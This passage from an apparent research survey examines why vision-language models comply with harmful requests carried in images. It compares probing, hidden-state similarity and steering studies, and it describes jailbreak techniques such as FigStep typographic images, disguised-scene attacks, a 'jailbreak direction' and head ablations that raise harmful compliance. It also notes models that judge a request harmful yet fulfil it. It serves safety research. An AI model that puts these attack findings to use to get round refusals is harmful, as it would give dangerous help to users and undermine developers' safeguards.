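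*When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) sets a higher bar for what counts as a warning, with scoring that rewards clear, informative safety warnings over generic refusals. Its benchmark covers 2,013 everyday situations whose risk isn't evident from the text alone. The best of 18 models responded safely to only 57.2% of the unsafe queries. These mostly involve dangers a user might run into by accident, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Wei and colleagues' shares. Still, it suggests that models are less likely to give a useful warning about what is in a picture than to use a phrase that matches a list.

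The scoring in *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models recognize harm in requests they fulfil. A judge model is given the image, the request and the answer, and it scores separately whether the answer shows awareness of the harm and whether it withholds help. An answer that shows awareness but helps anyway is "informed compliance", the behaviour that the recognition account describes. One that helps without showing awareness is "deflection". A refusal that shows no understanding of why the request is unsafe is a "blind refusal", which an ordinary refusal count would score as a success.

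This is a clear improvement on keyword matching, since "please note that" doesn't count as recognition by itself. But it detects recognition only when the model puts it into words. A model that recognizes the harm and helps without comment gets the same label as one that doesn't recognize it, so the rate of informed compliance is at best a lower bound on how often models recognize harm but don't refuse.

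### Comparing a model's verdict with its behaviour

The most direct test would be to ask a model whether a request is harmful, then give it the same request in a separate conversation and see what it does. Many benchmarks include only one of these steps. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025), for instance, measures whether a model can recognize that an image and text are unsafe together when each is harmless alone. Its second set detects oversensitive models, which would otherwise get full marks by calling everything unsafe. Identification scores can show a gap between recognizing harm and refusing only when compared with the model's behaviour on the same items.

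Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Safety for Whom?* for assistants that see through a user's smart glasses. They paired first-person video clips with 2,902 harmful requests and tested ten models, some of them from 2026. They asked each model what the user wanted to do, instructing it not to make moral judgments. In a separate question, they asked whether the action could plausibly cause harm and, if so, to whom, how and with what result. GPT-4.1 compared the replies with reference answers. A request counted as understood only if the model identified the intended action and scored at least three out of five on the harm question. Three human raters checked a sample of 225 replies, and GPT-4.1's verdicts agreed well with theirs (balanced accuracy 0.894).

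The models refused 50.2% of the requests whose harm they could explain and 24.4% of the rest, counting safe redirections as refusals. They gave the harmful help for about half of the first group. The difference in refusal rates is some evidence that recognizing harm affects behaviour, but the more capable models may be better at both recognizing harm and refusing.

*Streaming Tax* (Yang, Chen and Wang, 2026) compares streaming VLMs with the ordinary VLMs they were built from. Developers make a streaming VLM by further training an ordinary one to follow live video and decide when to speak. Most of the streaming models refused harmful requests less often than their original models, even when both processed the video in the same way. Yang and colleagues then asked the models whether fulfilling each of 200 harmful video requests would be harmful. For every streaming model, 77% to 98% of the decline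 in refusals came from requests that the model itself judged harmful but didn't refuse. The extra training seems to have left the models' ability to recognize harm mostly intact while making them less likely to refuse the requests they recognize as harmful.

A model that doesn't refuse a request doesn't always fulfil it. In the same study, streaming models often left requests unaddressed, and some narrated the video instead of answering. Some of the flagged requests may also have gone unanswered.

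Both studies support the idea that a model can call a request harmful and still not refuse it. They provide little evidence about harm in images because the harm was mostly in the words, as when a harmful text request is paired with an image. Han and colleagues treated the spoken request as the main evidence and used the video to identify who or what it referred to. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful queries in their video benchmark as explicit.

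Few paired tests of this kind use image-borne requests. The closest is probably the video study by Zhang, Fu and colleagues, but their models described what happens in a video, which is a weaker form of recognition than judging that a request about it is harmful.

### Why asking can create the recognition it measures

Asking a VLM whether a request is harmful affects how it uses the image, as well as revealing what it had already recognized. In most VLMs, the image comes before the typed text and each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the hidden states of the image are the same whatever the user types. The later tokens use those states differently depending on the prompt. For an image showing a laptop, a log-in page and a bank card in another person's name, the prompt "list the steps for this activity" leads the model to use the laptop, the log-in page and the order in which a person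 might use them, while "is this request harmful?" can lead it to use the name on the card, which the first prompt might have left unused.

Asking a model whether a request is harmful also changes its task from following the request to assessing it as text. The model may have learned these two tasks from quite different training examples. It may have seen many examples of labelling content as harmful but few of refusing a request in an image.

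A model may label a request harmful only because it was asked, but one that labels it harmless even when asked is unlikely to have noticed the harm unprompted. LLaVA-1.5-7B's 75.6% in the table above is therefore more informative than ShareGPT4V's 90.2%. With that score, LLaVA could have missed the harm in most of the image-borne requests even when asked directly, which would be hard to reconcile with the claim that it recognizes harm in the requests it fulfils. Confirming this would require its verdicts on the MM-SafetyBench items alone and a check that it had read the images.

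Better designs can reduce the problem. A researcher can ask the same question about harmless requests with similar images, to see how often the model says yes to anything that looks suspicious. Asking about the typed version of each request would also help. The question would then prompt the model equally in both formats, so a lower rate of yes answers for images would have to come from the format. Han and colleagues' neutral question about what the user wants also partly solves the problem, because it tests understanding without mentioning harm.

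Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check whether they recognize harm without asking them. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes an example.

On BBQ-V, a benchmark about social bias, five models refused an average of 75.9% of harmful requests that asked for an answer in words, but only 16.7% of those that asked them to mark a person or object in the image.

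One of the five, VisionReasoner-7B, writes a reasoning trace before each answer. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports that this reasoning favoured refusal on 64.5% of the BBQ-V requests, but the model marked a target in over 99% of them. So on at least 63% of the requests, it reasoned towards refusing and then complied. The main objections to self-checks and closing warnings don't apply here, because no one had asked the model about harm and the reasoning came before the answer.

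This result comes from only one model, VisionReasoner-7B, and may depend on the task format. The model refused 86.1% of the same benchmark's requests when it answered in words but 0.6% when it had to mark a target, perhaps because its training for that task never included declining. The typed instruction also specifies what to mark, so the model may have recognized the harm from the words and not from the picture.

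## Comparing hidden states for text and images with the same content

Researchers can avoid the problem with direct questions by reading a model's hidden states while it processes an ordinary prompt. The main evidence for the perception-failure account comes from such readings. Xu and colleagues gave VLMs the same content as a photograph and as a caption, then compared the resulting hidden states at the layers where refusals start.

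### Photographs and their captions

Xu and colleagues collected 20,531 photographs from two public datasets, one with 10,631 images of alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives and insulting gestures, and the other with 9,900 images of gore and pornography. A VLM from the LLaVA-NeXT (LLaVA-1.6) family captioned each photograph. The researchers then gave three VLMs, one of them from the same family, either the photograph or its caption and asked them to describe its toxic content. Llama-2-7B judged whether each answer was toxic.

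Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic answer for 88.7% of the captions about knives and 5.4% of the photographs. For LLaVA-1.6-Mistral the rates were 43.1% and 1.2%, and for InstructBLIP 30.6% and 0.2%. All three models did worse on photographs than on captions in all seven categories. On captions, they did about as well as their base models.

The user in these tests only wants a description, so the inputs are not image-borne requests in the sense that matters most here. In the examples that Xu and colleagues publish, the typed instruction is to describe the scene. For a photograph of a young man sipping a beer, LLaVA-1.6 describes his leather jacket and the dim bar behind him, and it's hard to see what a safe model should have done differently. LLaVA-1.6 avoided a toxic answer for only 0.25% of the alcohol photographs, so the judge must have counted nearly every description of a drink as toxic. Qwen-VL-Chat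 avoided one for 83.3% of the captions about alcohol, which looks more like excessive caution than safety.

The models treated a drink in a caption differently from a drink in a photograph, and that gap still needs explaining. But it doesn't mean they would miss the harm in a picture of somebody breaking into a bank account.

The captions may also have made the harm plainer than the photographs did. To estimate the best achievable result, Xu and colleagues trained a separate image classifier to filter out toxic pictures, and it caught 40.2% of them. Qwen-VL-Chat averaged about 75% on the captions. Either the classifier was poor, or many of the photographs don't look toxic.

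### Finding the layers where refusals start

To explain the gap, Xu and colleagues first searched for the safety-relevant layers. After every layer $j$, they multiplied the hidden state $H_j$ of the prompt's last token by $W$, the matrix that normally turns only the final state into word probabilities, and rescaled the results so that they add up to one:

$$P_j(x) = \text{softmax}(W H_j)$$

Here $P_j(x)$ is the probability that the model would give to word $x$ if it stopped at layer $j$. They then measured how much each word gained from one layer to the next:

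$$D_j(x) = \log \frac{P_j(x)}{P_{j-1}(x)}$$

The search stops at the first layer where the word with the largest $D_j$ is an apology. Xu and colleagues ran it on toxic texts that the model had refused, and it returned a range of layers for each model.

Because $D_j$ depends on a ratio, a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores higher than a word whose probability rises from 20% to 90%. "Sorry" can therefore score highest at a layer where the model is still very unlikely to say it. Repeating the search without the instruction to apologize, on texts that the model refuses anyway, would show whether that instruction affected the result.

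Two further tests suggest that the located layers matter for text. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the toxic words in each caption, then measured how much of the last token's attention went to those words at each layer. Attention is the mechanism by which one token takes in information from others. The share peaked around the located layers. Xu and colleagues then blocked attention to the toxic words in five layers at a time. Refusals fell most when they blocked the located layers, although the model could still attend to the toxic words in all the others.

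The blocking test is good evidence about how these models refuse text, and it doesn't depend on the word search being exact. It would be stronger if the researchers had also blocked an equal number of ordinary words for comparison. They also didn't run a matching test on photographs, which would mean blocking the patches that show the knife.

### What low similarity between a picture and its caption means

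Xu and colleagues next compared each photograph with its caption inside the model. They averaged the hidden states of all the image tokens at a layer, did the same for the caption's tokens, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. At the located layers, the similarity was well below what a version of CLIP gave for the same pairs. They concluded that these layers can't capture the meaning of an image as they do for text, and so can't judge the image's toxicity.

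The hidden states for a photograph and its caption can have low cosine similarity even if both encode harm in the same way. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, for topic, harm and format. A harmful caption might be (1, 1, 0) and a harmless one (1, −1, 0). If presenting the same content as a photograph adds 3 to the format number and changes nothing else, the photographs are (1, 1, 3) and (1, −1, 3). The harmful photograph then has a cosine similarity of only 0.43 with its own caption, but the harm number is still 1 for harmful content and −1 for harmless content.

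Hidden states in real models do seem to depend on whether the input is text or an image. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) reports that text tokens in language models point in roughly one direction and image tokens in another, so the similarity between the two is generally low, though how low depends on the model's design. According to *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026), image and text states gradually merge by the final layers in one common design and stay apart at every depth in two others. Low similarity is therefore normal for pictures of any kind, including those that models handle well. Xu and colleagues needed to show either that harmless photographs are closer to their captions than harmful photographs are to theirs, or that matched pairs are no closer than mismatched ones.

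Averaging hidden states over a whole image also makes the comparison harder. *LatentLens* (2026) compares each image token with the most similar text in the middle layers of several models. In some models, the similarities cluster at about 0.15 to 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.4, perhaps because some tokens represent the main object and others the background. The average for a photograph of a knife on a large table would mostly represent the table.

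The models' descriptions are also evidence against a loss of meaning. LLaVA-1.6 identified a six-shot revolver in one photograph and guessed the calibre of the bullets beside it. It called another, of a man with an injured eye, "graphic and intense" and mentioned a high level of violence. It had been asked only to describe the scene, so its response is closer to unprompted recognition of harm than to a failure of perception. However, the description doesn't establish that this recognition happened at the located layers, because the model may have recognized the harm while writing.

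Part of the argument can still hold, because most language models rescale a hidden state to a standard length before each layer uses it. In the example above, rescaling to length one leaves the harmful caption with a harm number of 0.71 and the harmful photograph with 0.30, because the format number makes up most of the photograph's length. A layer that needs 0.5 to start a refusal would start one for the caption but not for the photograph. On this version of the perception-failure account, the harm is present but too weak for the safety-relevant layers to act on. Cosine similarity doesn't show whether the harm is weak or missing altogether, and the two cases need different repairs.

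Closeness to text doesn't guarantee refusal, either. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) used separate embedding models to measure how close requests rendered as images were to their source text. It found that VLMs complied more often with the closer ones, largely because they were easier to read.

### Adding the caption to the picture inside the model

To test their explanation, Xu and colleagues changed the hidden states directly. At layer $j$, they averaged the states of the caption's tokens, $\text{mean}(T_j)$, and added the result to the state $I_j^k$ of every image token $k$:

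$$I_j^k \leftarrow I_j^k + \text{mean}(T_j)$$

They did this for five layers at a time. Refusals of toxic photographs rose considerably, especially when the researchers changed the layers they had identified using text. They took this as further evidence that poor alignment between image and text causes the failure.

The operation aligns the two, but it also gives the model the harm a second time, in a form that it already refuses, because the added states come from a caption that describes the harm. In the three-number example, adding the harmful caption to its photograph gives (2, 2, 3), with twice as much harm as before. Refusals should then rise even if the model had already recognized the harm in the photograph, much as they would if a user typed the caption beside the picture.

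Two controls would help, but Xu and colleagues report neither. The first would add the states of a harmless caption to a harmful photograph. If that also restored refusals, the cause would be the image format, since the added text would contain no harm. The second would add the states of a harmful caption to a harmless photograph. If the model refused that as well, the text alone would be enough to cause refusal. The experiment does establish that the located layers can start a refusal when suitable information arrives through the image tokens.

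### Retraining a model to align images with text

Xu and colleagues end their argument with a training method, Text-Guided Alignment (TGA). They trained their own VLM on the images and instructions used for LLaVA-1.5, but added a term to the training objective that rewards similarity between an image's hidden states and those of its caption.

For each training image, LLaVA-1.5-13B writes a caption, and a retrieval model finds a related text in a large collection. The VLM reads the caption alone, which gives a target for each layer. It then reads the retrieved text, the image and the instruction together. Let $\bar I_j$, $\bar C_j$ and $\bar R_j$ be the average hidden states of the image, the caption and the retrieved text at layer $j$. The added term, which training makes as small as possible, is

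$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} -\cos(\bar I_j, \bar C_j) + \log\left[1 + e^{-(\cos(\bar I_j, \bar C_j) - \cos(\bar R_j, \bar C_j))}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. The first part pulls the image towards its caption. The second is large when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is, which discourages the model from simply copying the retrieved text into the image's states.

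The table compares the resulting model with LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, which has the same base model. It gives the percentage of inputs for which each model avoided a toxic answer.

| Category | Base model, captions | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, photographs | TGA, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 27.45 | 1.05 | 20.65 |
| Gore | 12.31 | 0.56 | 9.48 |
| Insulting gestures | 43.18 | 0.78 | 22.73 |
| Alcohol | 32.52 | 0.25 | 17.92 |
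| Cigarettes | 22.57 | 0.17 | 17.29 |
| Guns | 52.46 | 1.95 | 30.83 |
| Knives | 45.91 | 1.22 | 29.42 |

On average, TGA recovered a little under two thirds of the base model's rate on captions. Image and caption states also became more similar, and scores on general vision benchmarks stayed about level with comparable models. Strengthening the base model's safety training on text did much less. When Xu and colleagues gave such a base model the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 training, the resulting VLM reached only 3% to 11%.

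This is the best evidence in the paper for the perception-failure account. TGA's training data contained no refusals of harmful images, so the refusals most likely came from the base model's training on text. As the account predicts, they appeared after the researchers made the hidden states for images more like those for text.

TGA uses a retrieved text as well as the image when it answers, so its response to a photograph of a gun may also draw on a text about guns. The retrieval collection contains 5,000 harmful texts that Vicuna-13B generated and about 1.15 million mostly harmless captions. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of retrieval by leaving the retrieved text out. TGA still refused more than LLaVA-1.5 did, and giving LLaVA-1.5 the retrieved text made little difference. Retrieval raised TGA's refusals further, but it isn't the whole explanation.

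It's also unclear whether TGA learned to refuse harmful content or certain objects. In the published examples, it declines to describe the man with the beer and a hand holding a cigarette. The general benchmarks would not reveal this over-refusal unless they included many such pictures. Harmless photographs of knives in kitchens and beer at weddings would be a better test.

Xu and colleagues briefly tested requests written as text in images, using FigStep. TGA resisted 17.4% of these, compared with 0.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and 2.9% for Qwen-VL-Chat. The improvement suggests that alignment also helps with requests in this form, but TGA still failed on more than four out of five.

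### Plots that separate text from images

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* examines the modality shift by comparing typed harmful requests with an image, with a caption in place of the image, and with neither. The researchers tested three VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and ShareGPT4V. They took the last token's hidden state at the top layer and plotted it with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Requests without an image fell in one region, whether or not they had a caption, and requests with any sort of image fell in another.

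A blank image contains no harmful content, but it moved the hidden states into the same region as the original pictures did and had almost the same effect on behaviour. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of the requests in the VLSafe set with their original pictures, 56.9% with a blank image and 1.9% without an image. Much of the shift therefore comes from the mere presence of an image, which is why the researchers' proposed correction subtracts an estimate of that effect.

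The plots can't show that the model's hidden states have lost information about harm, because PCA displays only the directions along which the states vary most. *False Sense of Security* (2025), a study of text inputs, found that malicious prompts and cleaned versions with the same structure fell close together in such plots, although their meanings differed. Format can dominate a plot even when the states contain information about harm in a direction that varies less.

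The separation might also reflect the answer the model is about to give. The top layer's state at the last token determines the first word of that answer, and LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly refused the text-only requests and mostly answered those with images. The states would therefore form two groups whatever caused the difference in behaviour. On a second set of requests, where adding an image changed the unsafe rate much less, the separation was also less clear. Either the modality shift or the difference in upcoming answers could explain that pattern.

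### Harmful and harmless requests written in images

Gong and colleagues came closest to the question with their FigStep images, which contain written requests. For each of three topics (illegal activity, hate speech and malware), they had GPT-4 write 50 harmless questions modelled on the harmful ones. They presented every question as plain typed text, as typed text with the full FigStep wording, and as a FigStep image with its harmless instruction. They then plotted the last layer's hidden states using t-SNE, which arranges points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay close together.

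For LLaVA-1.5-13B and the version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama-2-Chat, the hidden states for harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups in both typed formats but overlapped when the questions were in images. The second typed format contains all the words of the FigStep prompt, so the wording can't have caused the overlap. Gong and colleagues inferred that images are converted into hidden states without regard to the safety boundaries that the base model learned for text. CogVLM's states overlapped in all three formats, which is unsurprising because the model mostly misunderstood the typed questions.

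This comparison uses the same harmful content, includes harmless questions, and puts the harm in the image. If harmful and harmless requests become indistinguishable inside the model, the recognition account fails for these models. But the plots are weaker evidence than they look, because Gong and colleagues give no numerical measure of separation, and points that overlap in two dimensions can still be easy to separate in the several thousand dimensions of the original states.

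Using the last layer is a bigger problem. If the model refuses a typed harmful question and answers a harmless one, its first words will differ, and so will the last layer's states. If it answers both questions when they are given as FigStep images, it starts the same kind of numbered list, and the states will be similar. The states then overlap because the model complied, even if an earlier layer had encoded the harm.

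The typed control also undermines the assumption that separated hidden states lead to refusal. In the same paper's test on 50 questions, LLaVA-1.5-13B gave harmful answers to 60% of the questions typed in the full FigStep wording, although the plots for that wording show harmful and harmless requests clearly separated. The test covered ten topics and the plots only three, so the two results may not apply to the same questions. If they do, LLaVA distinguished harmful from harmless requests and often complied with the harmful ones anyway.

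### Repetitions on other models

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, looked at several layers instead of only the last one. They plotted the last token's hidden states in MiniGPT-v2 for harmful inputs from three benchmarks, including FigStep, and harmless inputs from three others. The two groups were mixed in the early layers, separated at around layer 15, and mixed again in the late layers. This is what we would expect if the model detects the difference and then loses it while preparing its answer.

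Wang and colleagues also repeated the comparison of images and text with the same meaning, and found that cosine similarity rose with depth. Xu and colleagues treat low similarity in the located layers as a sign that the model doesn't understand the image. Wang and colleagues think that the middle layers understand the input well but have not yet converted it into a form close to language. They attribute the failure to timing, because the attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) most important for refusal were concentrated in the earlier layers, before the model had fully interpreted the input. Removing the five most important heads raised the rate of harmful answers by 59 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67 in MiniGPT-v2, on inputs that the models had previously refused.

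Their separation of harmful and harmless inputs could reflect format alone, because the inputs came from different benchmarks. Every FigStep prompt has the same typed instruction and a page of black text, while the harmless sets consist of science questions and everyday photographs. Gong and colleagues' matched questions avoid this problem, but neither set of plots is conclusive.

*Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a result closer to Xu's for a newer model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. The paper compared the model's hidden states within 100 pairs of harmless prompts and 100 mixed pairs, each with one harmless and one harmful prompt. For typed prompts, the mixed pairs became less similar than the harmless pairs from about layer 9, and the gap was widest near layer 20. For harmful pictures with harmless typed text, there was no significant gap in those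 layers.

This design includes the harmless comparison that Xu and colleagues lacked, and it measures the last token instead of an average over the image. But cosine similarity is an insensitive measure of harm. In the three-number example, a harmful and a harmless caption have a similarity of 0, while the matching photographs have a similarity of 0.82. If the format number were 10 instead of 3, the photographs' similarity would be 0.98. The harm number is the same in each case, but the difference in similarity between harmless pairs and mixed pairs shrinks from 1 to 0.02, which would be easy to miss in an average over varied prompts.

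The rest of the study suggests that the model had information about which pictures were harmful. Li, Yao and colleagues trained a fixed set of extra input vectors to make the model refuse harmful pictures and answer harmless ones. With one version of these vectors, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision refused 81.9% of harmful prompts, up from 24.8%, while refusals of ordinary harmless prompts rose only from 0.25% to 0.5%. Because the vectors were the same for every prompt, the information about which pictures were harmful had to come from the prompt. Some of it may have come from the typed text, although the training set included harmless pictures with similarly worded questions to prevent this. The vectors also changed the states of harmful prompts much more than those of harmless ones, and this difference grew across layers 9 to 20, the same layers that had separated harmful from harmless text.

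*Contextual Image Attack* (2025) reports that InternVL2.5-78B's hidden states separated harmful from harmless prompts well when the prompts were text, but hardly at all at any layer when an image conveyed the request through a scene. The scenes were designed to disguise the request, though, so the model may not have understood what the user wanted.

The most recent evidence comes from the 2026 neuron study by Li and colleagues, which also supplied the refusal rates for ten open models. They found that five directions in hidden-state space were enough to capture the safety distinction for text, whereas images needed at least 50. The hidden states therefore seem to represent harm in images, but across more directions than harm in text. This may partly be because pictures can show the same harm in many more ways than a typed request can state it.

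Some newer models refuse requests written as plain text in an image nearly as often as typed ones, so the overlap that Gong and colleagues saw in 2023 may not occur in them. The paired comparison most worth repeating on current models is now the one for harm shown in pictures, using harmless pictures of the same objects as a control and separately checking that the model understood the scene.

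## Probes trained to tell harmful from harmless inputs

Probes test more directly than similarity scores or two-dimensional plots whether a model's hidden states contain information about harm. Two teams trained probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B and got opposite results. Zou and colleagues found that a probe could barely tell harmful requests from harmless ones when the prompt included an image, while Wei and colleagues found that a probe could do so almost perfectly. Much of this difference arises because the harm was in the image in Zou and colleagues' requests but in the typed text in Wei and colleagues' requests.

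### Probes on images and on captions

Zou and colleagues took 160 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, each with three images: a generated picture, the harmful words written out, and the picture with the words as a subtitle. The typed text was always harmless. For comparison, they took 160 ordinary questions about pictures from LLaVA's training data and put them into the same three formats. They then had the VLM caption every image and made a text version of each prompt by replacing the image with its caption.

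They used only eight of the benchmark's 13 topics, including fraud and malware. Models rarely refuse requests on the other five, such as legal advice and political lobbying, even when the requests are typed, so those topics couldn't provide a clear boundary between safe and unsafe text.

The researchers trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state at each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. The table gives the probes' approximate accuracy in the middle layers.

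| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with captions | Prompts with captions | 90% |
| Prompts with images | Prompts with images | 65% |
| Prompts with captions | Prompts with images | 60% |

In the last case, the probe labelled about 95% of the harmless image prompts safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. Zou and colleagues base their claim of a "safety perception distortion" on this bias toward "safe".

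The test set was small, with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in three versions each, but the 25-point gap between captions and images is too large to be chance. The training set is a bigger concern because it had fewer than 800 examples, while each hidden state has several thousand numbers. A probe trained on so few examples can fit quirks of the training data and miss a real pattern. The 65% is therefore closer to a minimum for what the hidden states contain than to an exact measurement.

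### Two objections to putting the harm in the image

Wei and colleagues argue that such data can't support the view that models comply because they fail to perceive the harm, since moving the harm into the image also rewords the typed text and makes abstract harms hard to recognize.

Rewording doesn't explain the drop from 90% to 65%, because the typed prompt was the same whether it came with the caption or the image.

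The objection about abstract harms is stronger, because a third of the harmful prompts had a picture with no words. If the probe had guessed on those, it would have needed only 72.5% on the other two thirds to reach 65% overall. The probe could therefore be moderately good at detecting written harm and unable to detect depicted harm.

Averaged over the eight topics, LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with about 22% of the typed requests, 18% of those with only a picture and 53% of those with only words rendered in an image. Pictures alone did not make the model less safe by this measure, so the failure that the probes are meant to explain occurred mainly with rendered text.

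However, the captions suggest that the pictures were at least slightly informative. To average 90%, the probe must have got at least about 70% right on captions of plain pictures, even if it was perfect on captions of images containing words. The VLM wrote those captions from the images, so it had extracted something from the pictures that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

The VLM could put the information into words when the prompt asked for a description, which weakens the idea that the information never enters the model. When the prompt asked for something else, the last token's hidden state contained much less of it, or contained it in a form that the probe couldn't use. But the captioning prompt included the user's request, which may have directed the model to the relevant part of the picture. The harmful and harmless captions may also have differed in subject matter,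 and a probe can reach 90% by learning that one set is about weapons and the other about buses.

### Measuring the shift towards "safe"

Zou and colleagues also measured how closely the shift in hidden state caused by an image aligns with the direction of safe text. At each layer, they calculated this modality shift for a group of prompts by subtracting the average state for the text versions from the average for the versions with images. They then took the cosine similarity between the shift and their direction from unsafe to safe text, where a higher value means the shift points more towards "safe".

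The cosine was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model fulfilled and below 0.2 for those it refused. Harmful text accompanied by a blank image also shifted towards "safe".

Zou and colleagues describe this as a clear correlation between the shift and the compliance rate. It rests on four groups of prompts, two of which they defined by outcome, so those two have compliance rates of 100% and 0% by construction. The gap between 0.7 and 0.2 is still informative, but it has two possible explanations. Fulfilled requests may lie further along the safety direction because the model misjudges their harm, or because it is about to answer them. The second is possible because Zou and colleagues chose topics on which the model usually refuses harmful text, so their safety direction also runs from refused to answered prompts.

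The way Zou and colleagues identified refusals could matter too, because they counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list. Wei and colleagues took many of their warning phrases, such as "illegal" and "unethical", from Zou and colleagues' paper. If these phrases were on the refusal list, an answer that gave harmful help and then called it illegal would count as a refusal in Zou and colleagues' study and as compliance with a warning in Wei and colleagues' study. Zou and colleagues' refused group would then include the cases that best fit the recognition account.

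### Displaced, mixed and absent signals

A probe trained on text can fail on images for different reasons. One is that the signal for harm is still present but displaced, so harmful images fall on the safe side of the text probe's boundary. Suppose that a hidden state has only two numbers, with harmless text at (0, 0) and harmful text at (4, 0). A probe trained on text then classifies a state as harmful when its first number is above 2. If harmless image prompts are at (−1, 3) and harmful ones at (1, 3), this probe classifies both as safe, but a probe trained on images puts its boundary at a first number of 0 and classifies both correctly.

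The shift measurement can't detect this. In the example, using an image instead of text moves the harmful state by (−3, 3), and the direction from harmful to harmless text is (−4, 0). The cosine between them is 0.71, about what Zou and colleagues found for fulfilled requests. Harmful and harmless images can therefore be perfectly separated even when the shift towards "safe" is strong.

The signal is mixed when the two groups overlap. Suppose the second number is always 3, and three harmless images have first numbers of −2, 0 and 2, while three harmful ones have −1, 1 and 3. Wherever a probe puts its boundary, it classifies at most four of the six images correctly, or 67%. The text-trained probe also gets four right. It labels all three harmless images safe, along with two of the three harmful ones. This nearly matches the whole pattern that Zou and colleagues report.

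Finally, the signal is absent when harmful and harmless images have the same states, for example (0, 3), so no probe can do better than chance.

| Signal for harm in images | Text-trained probe, tested on images | Image-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced | Labels harmful images safe but scores them higher than harmless ones | Almost always right |
| Mixed | Labels many harmful images safe | Better than guessing, worse than on text |
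| Absent | Scores harmful and harmless images alike | No better than guessing |

A displaced signal is consistent with both accounts. The harm is decodable, which is one sense of recognition, but any mechanism that learned its boundary from text would fail to respond. A mixed or absent signal is harder to explain under the recognition account. Zou and colleagues' 65% for image-trained probes suggests a mixed signal, unless the small training set explains the result.

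Many studies report only a probe trained on text, which isn't enough to tell whether the harm signal for image prompts is displaced, mixed or absent. In *Internal Activation Revision*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on text prompts as probes for each attention head of LLaVA-1.5-7B. On a second set of text prompts, about 85% of the heads stayed above 80% accuracy. On image prompts, accuracy fell to about 50% for nearly all heads. This supports Zou and colleagues on displaced states, but ruling out a mixed or absent signal would require probes trained on images.

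The 50% figure is also hard to interpret. Li, Geng and colleagues say their image set combined 500 harmful FigStep prompts with 500 from two parts of VLGuard. One part pairs safe images with unsafe questions, and the other contains questions about unsafe images. If that description is right, the set had few or no harmless requests, so the probes missed about half of the harmful prompts rather than guessing between two classes.

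*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a study of text-only models, found that a probe's decision threshold set on one dataset didn't carry over to another, even though both were text. The same probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well after the models were trained further as they had before, although this training rotated the direction for harm by up to 35 degrees. Researchers who test a text probe on images could report both its accuracy and how well it ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones. In the displaced example, the ranking is perfect but the accuracy is 50%.

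*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier at each layer on ordinary safe and unsafe inputs, then tested it on attacks it had never seen. The attacks generally scored between the safe and unsafe inputs, so they had weakened the harm signal without removing it completely. However, the disguised scenes in *Contextual Image Attack* left almost no separation.

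### Almost perfect separation when the harm is typed

Wei and colleagues used 7,290 harmful prompts from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, each with the harmful request typed out beside an image, and 3,000 harmless prompts from LLaVA's training data. They split the harmful prompts by whether the model refused them, then trained a linear probe to classify each prompt as harmless, refused or fulfilled.

The probe's F1 scores were close to perfect for all three classes in the middle and deep layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. (F1 combines the share of a class that the probe finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right.) Results were similar for ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B. In a PCA plot of layer 19 in LLaVA, the direction of greatest variation separated harmless from harmful prompts, and the next one separated refused from fulfilled ones. Wei and colleagues take this as support for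 their hypothesis that the models recognize harm but fail to refuse.

The result counts against the claim that adding any image destroys the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. But the probe could have learned that distinction from the typed words alone, so the result doesn't show that the model registers harm that only the image conveys.

Some of the probes' accuracy may come from cues other than harm. Wei and colleagues took their harmless prompts from ordinary questions about pictures, while their harmful prompts came with generated pictures, written keywords or both. Zou and colleagues converted their harmless questions to the same formats as the harmful ones, which removes the easiest cue and may explain part of the difference in accuracy. Each harmful request in Wei and colleagues' data also appears three times with different images. A fair test has to keep all three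 copies together in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the probe can recognize wording it saw in training.

The separation of refused from fulfilled requests is less surprising, because the last token's state at a deep layer largely reflects how the answer will begin.

### The jailbreak direction

To measure what an image contributes, Wei and colleagues used their direction from refused to fulfilled harmful prompts. They call it the jailbreak direction, scale it to length one, and write it as $d^{\ell}$ for layer $\ell$.

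For a given prompt, they subtracted the state without the image from the state with it, and measured how much of the difference $\Delta h^{\ell}$ lies along this direction. Dividing by the length of the difference makes layers comparable:

$$\tilde{s}^{\ell} = \frac{\Delta h^{\ell} \cdot d^{\ell}}{\lVert \Delta h^{\ell} \rVert}$$

This normalized shift tended to be above 0.3 for fulfilled harmful requests and below 0.1 for harmless ones. Fifty fulfilled and fifty refused prompts were enough to estimate the direction reliably. Directions from three benchmarks and three image formats were similar, with cosine similarities above 0.7 at layer 19.

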